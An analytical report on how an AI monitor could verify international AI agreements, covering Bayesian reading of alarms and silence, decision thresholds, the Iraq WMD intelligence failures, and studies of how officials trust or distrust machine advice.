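Bayes' rule also applies when the monitor stays silent. With the original rates, it stays silent for 10 per cent of states that have a project and 95 per cent of those that do not. The likelihood ratio is 10 ÷ 95, or about 0.1, so silence lowers the probability from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. But if B has a small, well-hidden site that the monitor would find only 10 per cent of the time, the ratio is 90 ÷ 95, and silence lowers the probability only from 2 per cent to 1.9 per cent.

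So silence is good evidence against a very large project but poor evidence against a modest one. It is still useful if it limits how large a hidden project could be. The AI Futures Project estimates that cutting computing power tenfold would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8 times. If the monitor stays silent, a government might therefore be justified in believing that B is years away from AGI, but not that B isn't trying to build it.

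A monitor can also fail to raise an alarm because it lacked data. If clouds covered a province for a month, or B stopped sending records from one of its ports, the absence of an alarm from there has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the estimate. The monitor's report has to state what it searched and the smallest site it could have found.

### How probable is probable enough?

Suppose a government must decide whether to act against B. Let *p* be the probability that the accusation is true. Let L1 be the loss from acting when B is innocent, and L2 the loss from failing to act when B is guilty. Assume for now that correct decisions cause no loss.

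If the government acts, its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × L1. If it does nothing, its expected loss is *p* × L2. Acting is better when *p* × L2 is larger than (1 − *p*) × L1, which rearranges to:

*p* > L1 / (L1 + L2)

Only the ratio of the losses matters, so the units can be arbitrary. Asking for an inspection does little harm if B is innocent. If a needless request has a loss of 1 and missing a covert project has a loss of 100, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 per cent. A military strike on an innocent state is far worse. If that loss is 50 and the loss from missing a project is still 100, the threshold is 50/150, or about 33 per cent.

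In the worked example, the alarm alone raises the probability to 27 per cent, which justifies an inspection but not a strike. Adding the engineer's independent testimony raises it to 77 per cent, which is above both thresholds. The base rate of 2 per cent is above the inspection threshold even before any alarm, which is an argument for agreeing on routine inspections in advance. In the search of 100,000 buildings, the probability for each flagged building is close to the 1 per cent inspection threshold, so it makes sense to look at more photographs before sending anyone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats satellite images and public information as most useful in combination with inspections of suspect sites.

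The simple formula sets the threshold for drastic action too low because it assumes that the action works. *Unsupervised Semi-Parametric Plug-in Likelihood-Ratio Detection for Covert Communications* (2026), a paper on detecting hidden radio transmissions, gives the general rule, which also counts the losses that remain after a correct decision. If a strike on a real project would prevent only half of the damage, because B has copies of the model elsewhere, the threshold rises from 33 to 50 per cent. If B could probably empty the building before inspectors arrived, so that an inspection prevented only a tenth of the loss, the threshold for inspecting would rise from 1 to 9 per cent.

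The losses are even more open to dispute than the probabilities. A minister who believes that a covert AGI project could end in human extinction might set L2 at 10,000. The threshold for a strike then drops to 0.5 per cent, and the base rate would justify bombing B even without an alarm. Few people would accept that conclusion. The most likely error is that L1 is too low, because a strike on an innocent nuclear power could start a war whose losses would also be in the thousands on this scale. When both losses are enormous and uncertain, the formula can't settle the argument, but it shows that the two sides disagree more about the losses from a war than about the evidence.

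It also shows when a disagreement over probability doesn't matter. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that he was in the compound at 60 per cent and other analysts put it at 40, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). President Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation". If the threshold for a raid had been 33 per cent, all three estimates would have supported a raid. If it had been 50 per cent, the lowest estimate would have counted against one, and Obama would have had to decide whom to believe.

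### How officials read a probability

Ministers rarely see this kind of arithmetic. They read a sentence in a summary and may not understand it as the writer meant it.

In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet allies a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls telling a State Department official that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. The official was startled, having assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

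Kent proposed fixed meanings for such phrases: "almost certain" for about 93 per cent, "probable" for about 75, "chances about even" for 50, "probably not" for 30 and "almost certainly not" for 7. Colleagues he called "poets" resisted, and the scheme did not prevail. He also separated judgements about what somebody knows, such as whether an airfield is military, from judgements about what nobody yet knows, such as whether its owners will lengthen the runway. An accusation about B's intentions may be the second kind, since B's leaders may not have decided what to do with their model.

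The confusion extended beyond one board. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* (Wark) surveyed how people understood such terms and found that they generally agreed on "probable" but disagreed much more about other terms. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military planners agreed that the plan had about a 30 per cent chance of success. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues) reports that the written advice to President Kennedy said only "a fair chance", which he took as favourable odds. Better word lists help somewhat. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) found that people better understood lists based on evidence about how readers interpret the terms than the official American and British lists.

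Numbers would avoid the ambiguity, but many intelligence officials distrust them. One of Kent's colleagues accused him of "bogus precision", and a 2007 US National Intelligence Estimate said that exact figures "would imply more rigor than we intend". The objection is strong here because the 2 per cent base rate above is invented, and a minister who sees "27 per cent" may assume that somebody measured it.

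*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested whether numbers create an illusion of rigour, which should make people keener to act. The study's 407 participants were national security officials, most of them military officers. They read fictional proposals, such as a raid to rescue hostages, with the chances given either in words or as percentages. In a group of 199 officials, average support for the raid was 5.3 out of 7 with words and 4.5 with percentages, while support for waiting for more information was 3.1 with words and 4.1 with percentages. In the other group, of 208, percentages made no clear difference to overall support for action.

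Officials did have trouble with numbers when they had to produce them. The 208 officials also estimated the chances that various statements about world affairs were true. Those using percentages scored 14 per cent worse on a standard measure of accuracy than those choosing from seven phrases, because they gave too many answers near 0 or 100. The weakest estimators accounted for most of the gap, and there was no significant difference among the better half. Training may help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements.

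The main reply to the charge of false precision is that a decision to strike or wait depends on a probability even if nobody writes it down. Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, argues that analysts can form such subjective estimates coherently and that sound choices sometimes logically require them. A vague phrase hides the estimate and lets each reader substitute a different one. An analyst can show how weak the basis for an estimate is by giving a range and the assumptions behind it, such as 8 to 67 per cent for base rates of 0.5 to 10 per cent. From a range that wide, a minister can also see that further evidence could easily change the answer, which would not be clear from "27 per cent" or "low confidence" alone.

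The experiments only partly support this reply. In the hostage scenario, Friedman and colleagues told every official that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information, and the percentages came from human analysts. They did not test how officials respond to a machine's percentage presented without such caveats.

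## Why did governments believe the claims about Iraqi weapons?

Iraq is the best-documented case of governments acting on a false accusation about secret weapons. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and with "moderate confidence" that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States, Britain and their allies invaded five months later and found neither stockpiles nor a revived nuclear programme.

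Official investigators then read the secret files and questioned the people who wrote them, so readers can trace the evidence from its sources to the leaders who used it. The main American accounts are the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) and the *Case Study* in the 2005 report of the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb. In Britain, Lord Butler led a review in 2004, and Sir John Chilcot led a much longer inquiry that reported in 2016.

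### From the estimate to the invasion

Iraq had a record of making and hiding weapons of mass destruction. It used chemical weapons in its war with Iran in the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors uncovered a nuclear programme far larger than any intelligence service had suspected, and Iraq did not admit to making biological weapons until 1995. When the inspectors left in 1998, after Saddam Hussein stopped them from working, American agencies lost their best source of information. Even so, the agencies saw no major steps towards reviving the nuclear programme as late as December 2000, and no evidence of large-scale chemical weapons production through 2001.

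The October 2002 estimate was much more alarming. Senator Richard Durbin requested it on 9 September and the agencies printed it on 1 October, although such estimates typically take three to six months. Most of the agencies judged that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. They also judged that it had resumed making chemical agents and probably held 100 to 500 tonnes of them, that its biological programme had grown since 1991, and that it was developing drones, probably to spread biological agents. A week earlier, the British government had published a dossier claiming that Iraq could deploy some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Congress authorised the use of force that October.

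In November 2002 the UN Security Council unanimously demanded that Iraq disarm and admit inspectors, who returned on the 27th. On 5 February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented the American case to the council. He described factories for biological weapons on trucks and railway wagons, and tubes for enriching uranium, and said that his statements were "not assertions".

The UN's chemical, biological and missile inspectors, led by Hans Blix, made 731 inspections at 411 sites before they left in March. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which handled nuclear questions, had made another 218 at 141 sites by 7 March. That day, Blix told the Security Council that his teams had found no evidence of the mobile factories and needed months, not years, to finish. The IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The inspectors had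 found a few empty chemical warheads and a type of missile that flew further than UN rules allowed, and Iraq was destroying the missiles under their supervision. Blix later told the BBC that his teams had found something at only three of the sites that intelligence services suggested, and no banned weapons at any of them.

After the invasion began on 20 March, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not tried to rebuild its nuclear programme. The agencies had got almost nothing right except the missiles.

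### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy thousands of tubes made of a strong aluminium alloy. CIA analysts concluded that the tubes were for the rotors of gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Experts at the Department of Energy, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, thought the tubes were a poor fit for centrifuges and believed Iraq wanted them for 81-millimetre artillery rockets.

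The WMD Commission considered the tubes' purpose a technical question that the agencies could have answered at the time. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, and were made of the same alloy. Fourteen other countries used that alloy in rockets. The US Army's specialists nevertheless called a rocket use "highly unlikely", which made the CIA more confident that the tubes were for centrifuges. The Army's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket. When a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, the agency refused because it had already decided what the tubes were for.

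The evidence was more evenly balanced on whether the tubes would work in a centrifuge. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that they could enrich uranium, but inefficiently. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 such centrifuges to produce enough for one bomb a year, and it was seeking enough tubes for at least 100,000. The Energy Department pointed out that no country seeking its first bomb had ever run so many. Analysts who thought the tubes were for centrifuges treated the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign that the purchase was important, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department a higher price, $19.27.

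Every agency agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges. The CIA stressed this agreement to senior officials, though it also mentioned the dispute over the tubes' likely purpose. Many analysts came to treat Iraq's ability to use the tubes this way as evidence that it intended to.

The Energy Department's dissent was also weaker than it looked, because the department rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It cited other purchases, the movements of nuclear scientists and reports about African uranium. The CIA and the military's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. The estimate's phrase "most agencies" therefore covered two groups with incompatible reasons. An Energy Department analyst later admitted that the department had not wanted to deny the programme's revival just before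 a war. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the overall nuclear judgement.

### Curveball

An Iraqi chemical engineer code-named "Curveball," who had sought asylum in Germany, told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The Germans would not let Americans question him, and the DIA's human intelligence service considered itself a "conduit" with no duty to vet him. Checking his claims was left to analysts, who could judge whether his story was technically plausible but not whether he had seen what he described.

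Three other informants each gave one report that seemed to confirm the story. One of them recanted in October 2003. Another had come through an Iraqi exile group, and the DIA warned colleagues in May 2002 that he was a fabricator. But it did not withdraw his report, so his claims went into the October 2002 estimate and Powell's speech.

There were several warnings about Curveball. Satellite images from 2001 showed a wall across the route he said the trucks used, but analysts speculated that Iraq had put it up temporarily to fool the satellites. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it believed much of his reporting but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. That autumn a representative of the service handling him told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be inventing things.

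At a meeting on 19 December, an officer from that division argued that nobody had properly vetted Curveball. The CIA's analyst for Iraqi biological weapons answered that his information was detailed, accurate and supported by another source, and her view prevailed. The division chief recalls warning the CIA's deputy director before Powell's speech, and warning the director, George Tenet, the night before the speech. The deputy director did not remember the warning, and Tenet denied discussing Curveball with the division chief. Powell had spent days removing doubtful material from his speech, but the WMD Commission found no evidence that anyone told him about the doubts over Curveball.

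After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret work began at his workplace. He had also been abroad at the time of a fatal 1998 accident he claimed to have witnessed. The CIA first questioned him in March 2004, when he could not explain the wall, and it recalled his reports in May.

### The Niger documents

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA three reports about an alleged agreement by Niger to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium concentrate. The CIA asked a former American ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to visit Niger. A former prime minister of Niger told Wilson that he knew of no such contract, but he recalled an Iraqi delegation in 1999 that he thought had wanted to discuss uranium.

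On 9 October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome documents about a supposed deal for Iraq to buy uranium from Niger. The State Department's intelligence bureau soon warned that they might be fake. CIA analysts did not obtain copies for several months and continued to answer officials' questions without mentioning the warning. In his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003, President George W. Bush cited a British claim that Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa, and nobody in the intelligence agencies had asked him to remove the line.

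When the IAEA received copies of the documents describing a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq, its experts immediately recognised them as forgeries. The letterhead and signatures were wrong, and one document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA withdrew its reports on the sale in April 2003, after the invasion had begun. The Butler review still considered the British claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa well founded, because that claim rested on other intelligence.

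These documents influenced the American estimate less than their later fame suggests. The agencies left the uranium claim out of their key judgements, and only the Energy Department gave it much weight. But a simple check would have exposed the forgery, and nobody at the CIA did one for months.

### Bad practice, political pressure or a reasonable mistake?

Both American inquiries mainly blamed poor analysis and a lack of good sources. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that most of the estimate's major judgements went further than the underlying reports. One cause was "layering", in which analysts build one judgement on another and leave out the doubts attached to the first. For example, satellite images showed tanker trucks of a type Iraq had used to move chemical weapons in the 1980s. Analysts inferred that the trucks were carrying chemical weapons again, then that the army already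 had such weapons, and then that Iraq must have restarted production. A later review of the site with some of the strongest signs of chemical weapons concluded that the activity there was ordinary maintenance and supply work.

Errors about one type of weapon also affected judgments about another. A chemical weapons specialist told the WMD Commission that specialists in the field had been coming to think Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme, until Curveball's reports on biological weapons "pushed" them back.

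British agencies had similar problems. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004), the Butler review criticised the Secret Intelligence Service for failing to check its human sources properly. The Acronym Institute records that the service had to withdraw important claims after the war because they were unreliable, but that the review found no deliberate distortion by politicians.

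The American inquiries also found no evidence that political pressure had changed analysts' conclusions. But the WMD Commission relied heavily on what analysts told it, and it had no authority to investigate how policymakers used intelligence, according to SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*. Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) objected that the commission therefore could not say whether the White House had pushed the agencies too hard. An earlier Carnegie article, *Intelligence Failures* (2004), treated the sudden change in the October estimate as a sign of undue influence, but not proof.

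Analysts can be under pressure without being given an order. The CIA's ombudsman thought its Iraq analysts had worked under more pressure than any others in the agency's history, because senior officials demanded so much from them for so long. After the invasion, two analysts who wanted to correct the record said their managers had made them leave their unit. But political pressure for war cannot explain why the estimates of Iraq's biological weapons began to rise in 2000, before Bush took office, or why intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed Iraq had banned weapons.

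There is stronger evidence that leaders exaggerated the intelligence they received. Senator Jay Rockefeller's committee later compared official statements with the intelligence behind them, and he said the administration had presented unsubstantiated or contradicted claims as fact (Federation of American Scientists, *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*). Paul Pillar, a former senior US intelligence officer, said the agencies had judged Saddam unlikely to use weapons of mass destruction against America unless it invaded. *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (Duck of Minerva, 2012) quotes his view that Bush would have found his case for war turned upside down if he had read the agencies' report.

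The political scientist Robert Jervis was less hard on the analysts. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, which Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets* reviews, he argued that better practice would have made the agencies less confident but would not have reversed their conclusion, because the most plausible reading of what they knew was that Iraq still had banned weapons. Saddam had obstructed inspectors for years, even though his country suffered greatly for it. Only a handful of his advisers knew that the weapons did not exist, and some of his generals were surprised when he told them shortly before the war. The WMD Commission agreed that more imaginative analysis would probably not have produced the right answer.

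Jervis's argument is convincing for chemical and biological weapons but weaker for the nuclear programme. The CIA's and the DIA's nuclear judgement depended on the aluminium tubes, and a fair reading of the evidence suggested that the tubes were for rockets. Better work could well have reversed that judgement, which was also the most frightening one.

According to an essay in E-International Relations, Jervis thought that an intelligence estimate that expressed more doubt would not have prevented the war, because the administration had already made up its mind.

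### Why France, Germany and Russia refused

France, Germany and Russia led the opposition to the war, and on 5 March 2003 they said they would not allow a resolution authorising force to pass. Their leaders differed in how much they doubted the evidence. Vladimir Putin said in October 2002 that Russia had no trustworthy information that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Germany's foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, told an audience that included the US defence secretary, "Excuse me, I am not convinced". But Jacques Chirac, the French president, told TIME in February 2003 that Iraq probably had such weapons.

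The three governments were united by their view of what to do. In a joint memorandum of 24 February, they wrote that suspicions remained but nobody had given evidence that Iraq still had banned weapons. They proposed to strengthen inspections, which they said had only just reached full pace. A government could believe that Iraq probably had chemical weapons and still see no need for war while inspectors were searching the country and Iraq was destroying missiles.

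Governments that refused to support the war also had motives other than doubt about the evidence. Gerhard Schröder, the German chancellor, had ruled out joining a war during his election campaign in the summer of 2002, before the American estimate existed. French and Russian companies had commercial interests in Iraq, and neither government wanted Washington to decide alone when to overthrow another state. Doubts about the evidence made it easier to refuse, and were probably a larger part of Russia's position than of France's. Better evidence of old chemical shells would probably not have changed any of the three votes, though proof of a nuclear weapon close to completion might have.

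### Would an AI monitor repeat these failures?

The agencies' most damaging failure was their strong prior belief that Iraq had weapons. Analysts started from a reasonable suspicion and ended up demanding proof that Iraq did *not* have them. In twelve years, the agencies produced no paper on the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his stocks. An AI monitor could reduce this problem by stating the base rate it starts from, so that a government can reassess the same evidence with a lower one. It could also test every item against an innocent explanation, which the CIA declined to do with the Italian rocket. But if its developers trained it on old intelligence reports, it might learn the assumptions of the people who wrote them. Copies of one model would also tend to make the same mistake, so if every agency used the same model, the problem could be worse than in 2002, when the Energy and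 State departments at least had their own experts.

Counting one source several times is the failure that a monitor could reduce most. In 2002 analysts often could not tell whether a series of CIA reports came from one person or several. When the DIA declared an informant a fabricator, analysts had to remember the warning, because nobody had attached it to his report. If the monitor's file gives the origin of every item, software could recalculate every estimate that depended on a source later found to be false. This works only when the origin is known. Allied services shared reports on Iraq without naming their sources, and so mistook repetition for confirmation. A monitor that received similar anonymous reports would make the same mistake.

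A monitor might make it more tempting to treat missing evidence as a sign of concealment. In one memorandum for a senior official, the CIA wrote that years of fruitless searches for Iraq's mobile factories "indicate they are well hidden". Small AI projects can escape detection, so an accuser could explain away every failed search in the same way, and might sometimes be right. The best protection is to write down before a search what the monitor should find if the accusation is true. Inspectors can disprove a report of 100,000 H100-equivalents in a particular warehouse, but nobody can disprove a claim that state B has a covert project somewhere.

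The monitor should also record where and how often it looks. American analysts noticed more of the suspicious tanker trucks from March 2002, the month American satellites began to photograph many more sites. The WMD Commission thought the extra photography might explain at least part of the increase. A monitor with a complete log of its observations could correct for such a change automatically. Without that log, a government that ordered closer surveillance of a rival might mistake the extra sightings for extra activity.

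Caveats would probably still disappear on the way to leaders. The estimate warned that the agencies knew less about Iraq's nuclear programme than they had before the Gulf War, but the warning came on page 13, after two statements that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. The key judgements lost phrases such as "we assess" when officials reconciled them with a paper for the public. In Britain, Butler found that the published dossier had left out warnings about the limits of the intelligence (RFE/RL, 2004). Tony Blair, the prime minister, had called that intelligence "extensive, detailed and authoritative", and Butler thought this description might have made it seem firmer than it was (PBS, 2004).

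A monitor could include every caveat in its report, but a minister would usually read a summary by someone else or by another AI. A bare "95 per cent" is at least as easy to repeat without its assumptions as "high confidence", so a monitor might make the loss of caveats worse. *The Limits of Intelligence*, Wilson Quarterly's summary of an article by Jervis, says that presidents also want clear answers, both to win public support and to feel sure that they have chosen the right policy. Britain responded by making caveats more prominent. *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, a chapter of Chilcot's report, records testimony that since Butler's review the front page of each assessment has carried a box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence. A monitor's report could have a similar box that gives the probability and its main weakness in one sentence.

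The last failure was that intelligence agencies discounted what inspectors found. IAEA inspectors concluded that Iraq's account of the tubes matched the evidence on the ground, but the CIA suggested that Iraq had fooled them. Other inspectors found no weapons work at a vaccine institute that the agencies had listed as a likely site, and analysts blamed the inspectors' inexperience. Governments could agree in advance how much an inspection result would change the monitor's estimate. The monitor would then have to lower its estimate after a clean inspection, and an accuser who ignored the result would have to explain why. This would make the monitor less likely to discount inspections, but a government could still trust its own analysts instead. Inspectors might also have an easier task than in Iraq, because a vaccine plant that could make weapons can look innocent, whereas an undeclared hall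 full of AI chips is itself a breach. They would lose that advantage if the accused state could move the chips before inspectors arrived.

### Where the analogy breaks down

The American and British leaders who used the intelligence on Iraq were already inclined to act, and many American analysts thought war inevitable by the time they wrote the October estimate. A government that receives an accusation of a covert AGI project may be reluctant to act, because confronting a nuclear power over a data centre would be dangerous. Ministers might look for reasons to do nothing, and would then be likely to let the caveats outweigh the warning. Iraq is an example of willing leaders reading too much into weak evidence, so it offers little guidance on how reluctant leaders would treat a strong case.

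Iraq also had a known history of building banned weapons, using some of them and lying about them, and UN resolutions required it to prove that they were gone. No state has yet been caught with a covert AGI project, and no treaty puts a similar burden of proof on any government, so officials would have less reason to presume guilt. Rivalry could still lead them to presume it, especially if the accused state had openly said that it meant to lead the world in AI.

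The agencies had previously underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but inspectors then found that it had been much closer, so analysts in 2002 were determined not to miss a programme again. The false alarm that followed made later American warnings harder to believe, including the accurate ones about Ukraine in 2022. A government that drew lessons only from 2003 might set its AI monitor to accuse less readily, and so miss the kind of project the agencies missed in 1990.

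## Would officials trust the machine too much or too little?

The officials who misjudged Iraq were relying on reports from other people, and an AI monitor would add advice from a machine. People sometimes follow such advice when it is wrong and ignore it when it is right. Nobody has tested how a cabinet would respond to a machine's accusation against another state. The evidence comes from simpler tasks, from officials' reactions to a hypothetical case, and from governments that acted on automated accusations against their own citizens.

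### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a military task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

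After most answers, participants received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The instructions described this adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested. Its recommendation was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answer, and did so 23 per cent of the time.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, using a short quiz and questions about what they had heard, used and programmed. Among people who received AI advice, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent at the lowest scores, rose to 25 per cent as scores increased, then fell to 16 per cent at the highest. They conclude that people who know nothing about AI tend to distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much because they haven't learned its limits, and people who know a lot are better at judging when to rely on it.

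The evidence for the last stage is the weakest. People who rarely change their answers may have good judgement or may just be stubborn, and the most knowledgeable participants changed theirs less often than the supposedly averse beginners. Horowitz and Kahn offer some direct support. Among people who had done badly in practice, accuracy in using the algorithm's advice rose with AI background, from about 50 per cent to nearly 70. But very few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 answered both quiz questions correctly. Most were also poor at the task, so they had good reason to take advice. The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, barely better than guessing.

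Telling participants that an algorithm had been extensively tested made those who already trusted AI more than average much more likely to follow it, but had less effect on those who trusted AI less. A government that publishes good test results for its monitor may therefore persuade mainly the ministers who already trust AI.

### Are future officers better at this?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. When the researchers counted only rounds in which the advice was wrong, and adjusted for age, sex, skill in practice, and knowledge of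 and attitudes to AI, the rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

The cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds, and the public in 45.1 per cent. Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was much more common than overtrust, and that whatever protected the cadets from overtrust did not reduce their aversion.

Those rejection figures are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the algorithm disagreed with the participant's first answer. But they report 1,592 such rounds for the public, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have disagreed with the participant only about half the time. If the count includes rounds in which the participant was already right and the algorithm agreed, many of the "rejections" were people keeping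 a correct answer. Kahn and colleagues also caution that someone who ignores advice may be confident in their first answer and have nothing against algorithms.

The difference between the cadets and the public in following wrong advice is more reliable, though its cause is unclear. The cadets' training in military decisions and AI may have helped, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent right in the practice rounds against 52 per cent for the public. They took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. Encouragingly, the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whether it was a human or an algorithm. How well the adviser had been tested made almost no difference to the public comparison group.

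### Why a more accurate machine may get fewer checks

A more accurate monitor would not necessarily make officials better at judging when to trust it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. This is probably because checking takes effort. Someone who checks a reliable machine a hundred times and finds nothing wrong will reasonably check less often, and will be out of practice when the machine fails.

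The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took a little extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

Greater accuracy can be worth having even if it worsens automation bias, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a mediocre machine makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations and wary analysts catch 150 of them, so 50 get through. A much better machine makes only 10 mistakes, but the analysts have almost stopped checking and catch just one, so 9 get through. Automation bias is far worse with the better machine, but the government makes fewer mistakes.

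But the 9 remaining mistakes may matter most. A rival that wanted to frame state B could plant false records after years of correct reports had made everyone careless. Most of those correct reports would also come from easy cases, such as clearing ordinary buildings. A minister told that the monitor is "99.9 per cent accurate" may apply that figure to an accusation of a covert AGI project, even though the monitor has no record of judging such cases.

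People can also trust a machine too much when it raises no alarm. Psychologists call the resulting failure to act an error of omission. The aircraft experiments did not test for this, since participants who received no recommendation could not revise their answers. This kind of error could be the more serious problem for a monitor, because after five years without an alarm, a government might cut the human analysts who would have looked for a covert project by other means.

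### What senior British officials wanted to see

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) is the most relevant study of senior officials. It was commissioned by two British bodies, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute spoke to 30 people, including intelligence analysts and other government officials. They then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials had to respond to a threat to election security using invented results from a plausible AI classifier.

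The officials scrutinised these results much more closely than they normally scrutinise intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with a model whose reasoning they could not follow. They were more willing to trust its findings when non-AI sources that people could interpret supported them. They considered AI-assisted intelligence good enough to start an investigation or decide where to look next, but not to justify high-stakes action by itself.

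They also trusted the AI more to identify events than to explain what had caused them. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, makes a distinction like Sherman Kent's between puzzles, which more information can solve, and mysteries, which may have no definite answer yet. British officials would probably trust an AI monitor more on whether a warehouse in state B contains 100,000 H100-equivalents than on what B's leaders intend to do with them.

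The exercise cannot show whether the officials were too sceptical overall, because Hughes and colleagues measured what would make them feel confident, and the fictional case had no true answer to score them against. The officials also knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful. They took part in January 2024, when they had much less experience of AI than officials have now. Hughes and colleagues expected the demand for reassurance to decline as AI became more familiar. If Horowitz and Kahn are right about the effects of a little knowledge, that change could take officials from excessive doubt to excessive trust.

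Officials with technical expertise also led the discussion, and those without it were left out of parts of it. One participant said they knew so little about AI that they "didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". In a real cabinet, this could leave the judgement to the one or two ministers who felt comfortable with the technology, whether or not they understood it well. Hughes and colleagues recommend basic training, short expert briefings just before important decisions, and reports with a plain summary for everyone and technical details on request.

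The officials were sceptical because they knew that the evidence came from an AI, but they might not be if they read it in an ordinary intelligence report. People interviewed for the study generally thought that a final assessment would seldom need to say more about AI than that analysts had used it. Analysts would turn the system's error rates and other measurements into a single confidence rating and combine that with everything else they knew. This would spare ministers a lot of detail, but a minister who would have questioned a machine's accusation might accept it from a trusted analyst without realising how much it depended on the machine.

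### Analysts and language models

Analysts would therefore need to judge accurately how far to trust the monitor. Recent studies of large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots, offer mixed evidence on how well analysts might do this.

In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave German soldiers a task similar to judging an accusation against a state. The soldiers read about the sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Western governments blamed an air strike by Syria's air force, while Syria, Russia and Iran said that conventional bombs had hit a rebel store of poison gas. All 29 soldiers had the same 50 news articles, many of them irrelevant. Fourteen could use an LLM-based tool that answered questions and summarised the articles, and the other 15 had an ordinary keyword search. They had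 25 minutes to answer questions and another 5 to judge how likely various claims were. Seven experienced analysts did the same work without a time limit, taking almost four hours on average, and their answers were the standard for assessing the soldiers' answers.

Soldiers with the AI tool scored 18.2 points on average, compared with 11.5 for those without it. They did clearly better on questions with short factual answers, such as how many people had been injured, but not on questions that required longer arguments about conflicting information. Their probability estimates were also closer to the experts'. They were no more confident in their judgements than the soldiers without AI, so the tool did not make them overconfident, at least within half an hour. However, the groups were small, and a "correct" answer was one that matched the experts'. One of the four researchers also worked for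 the AI company Aleph Alpha.
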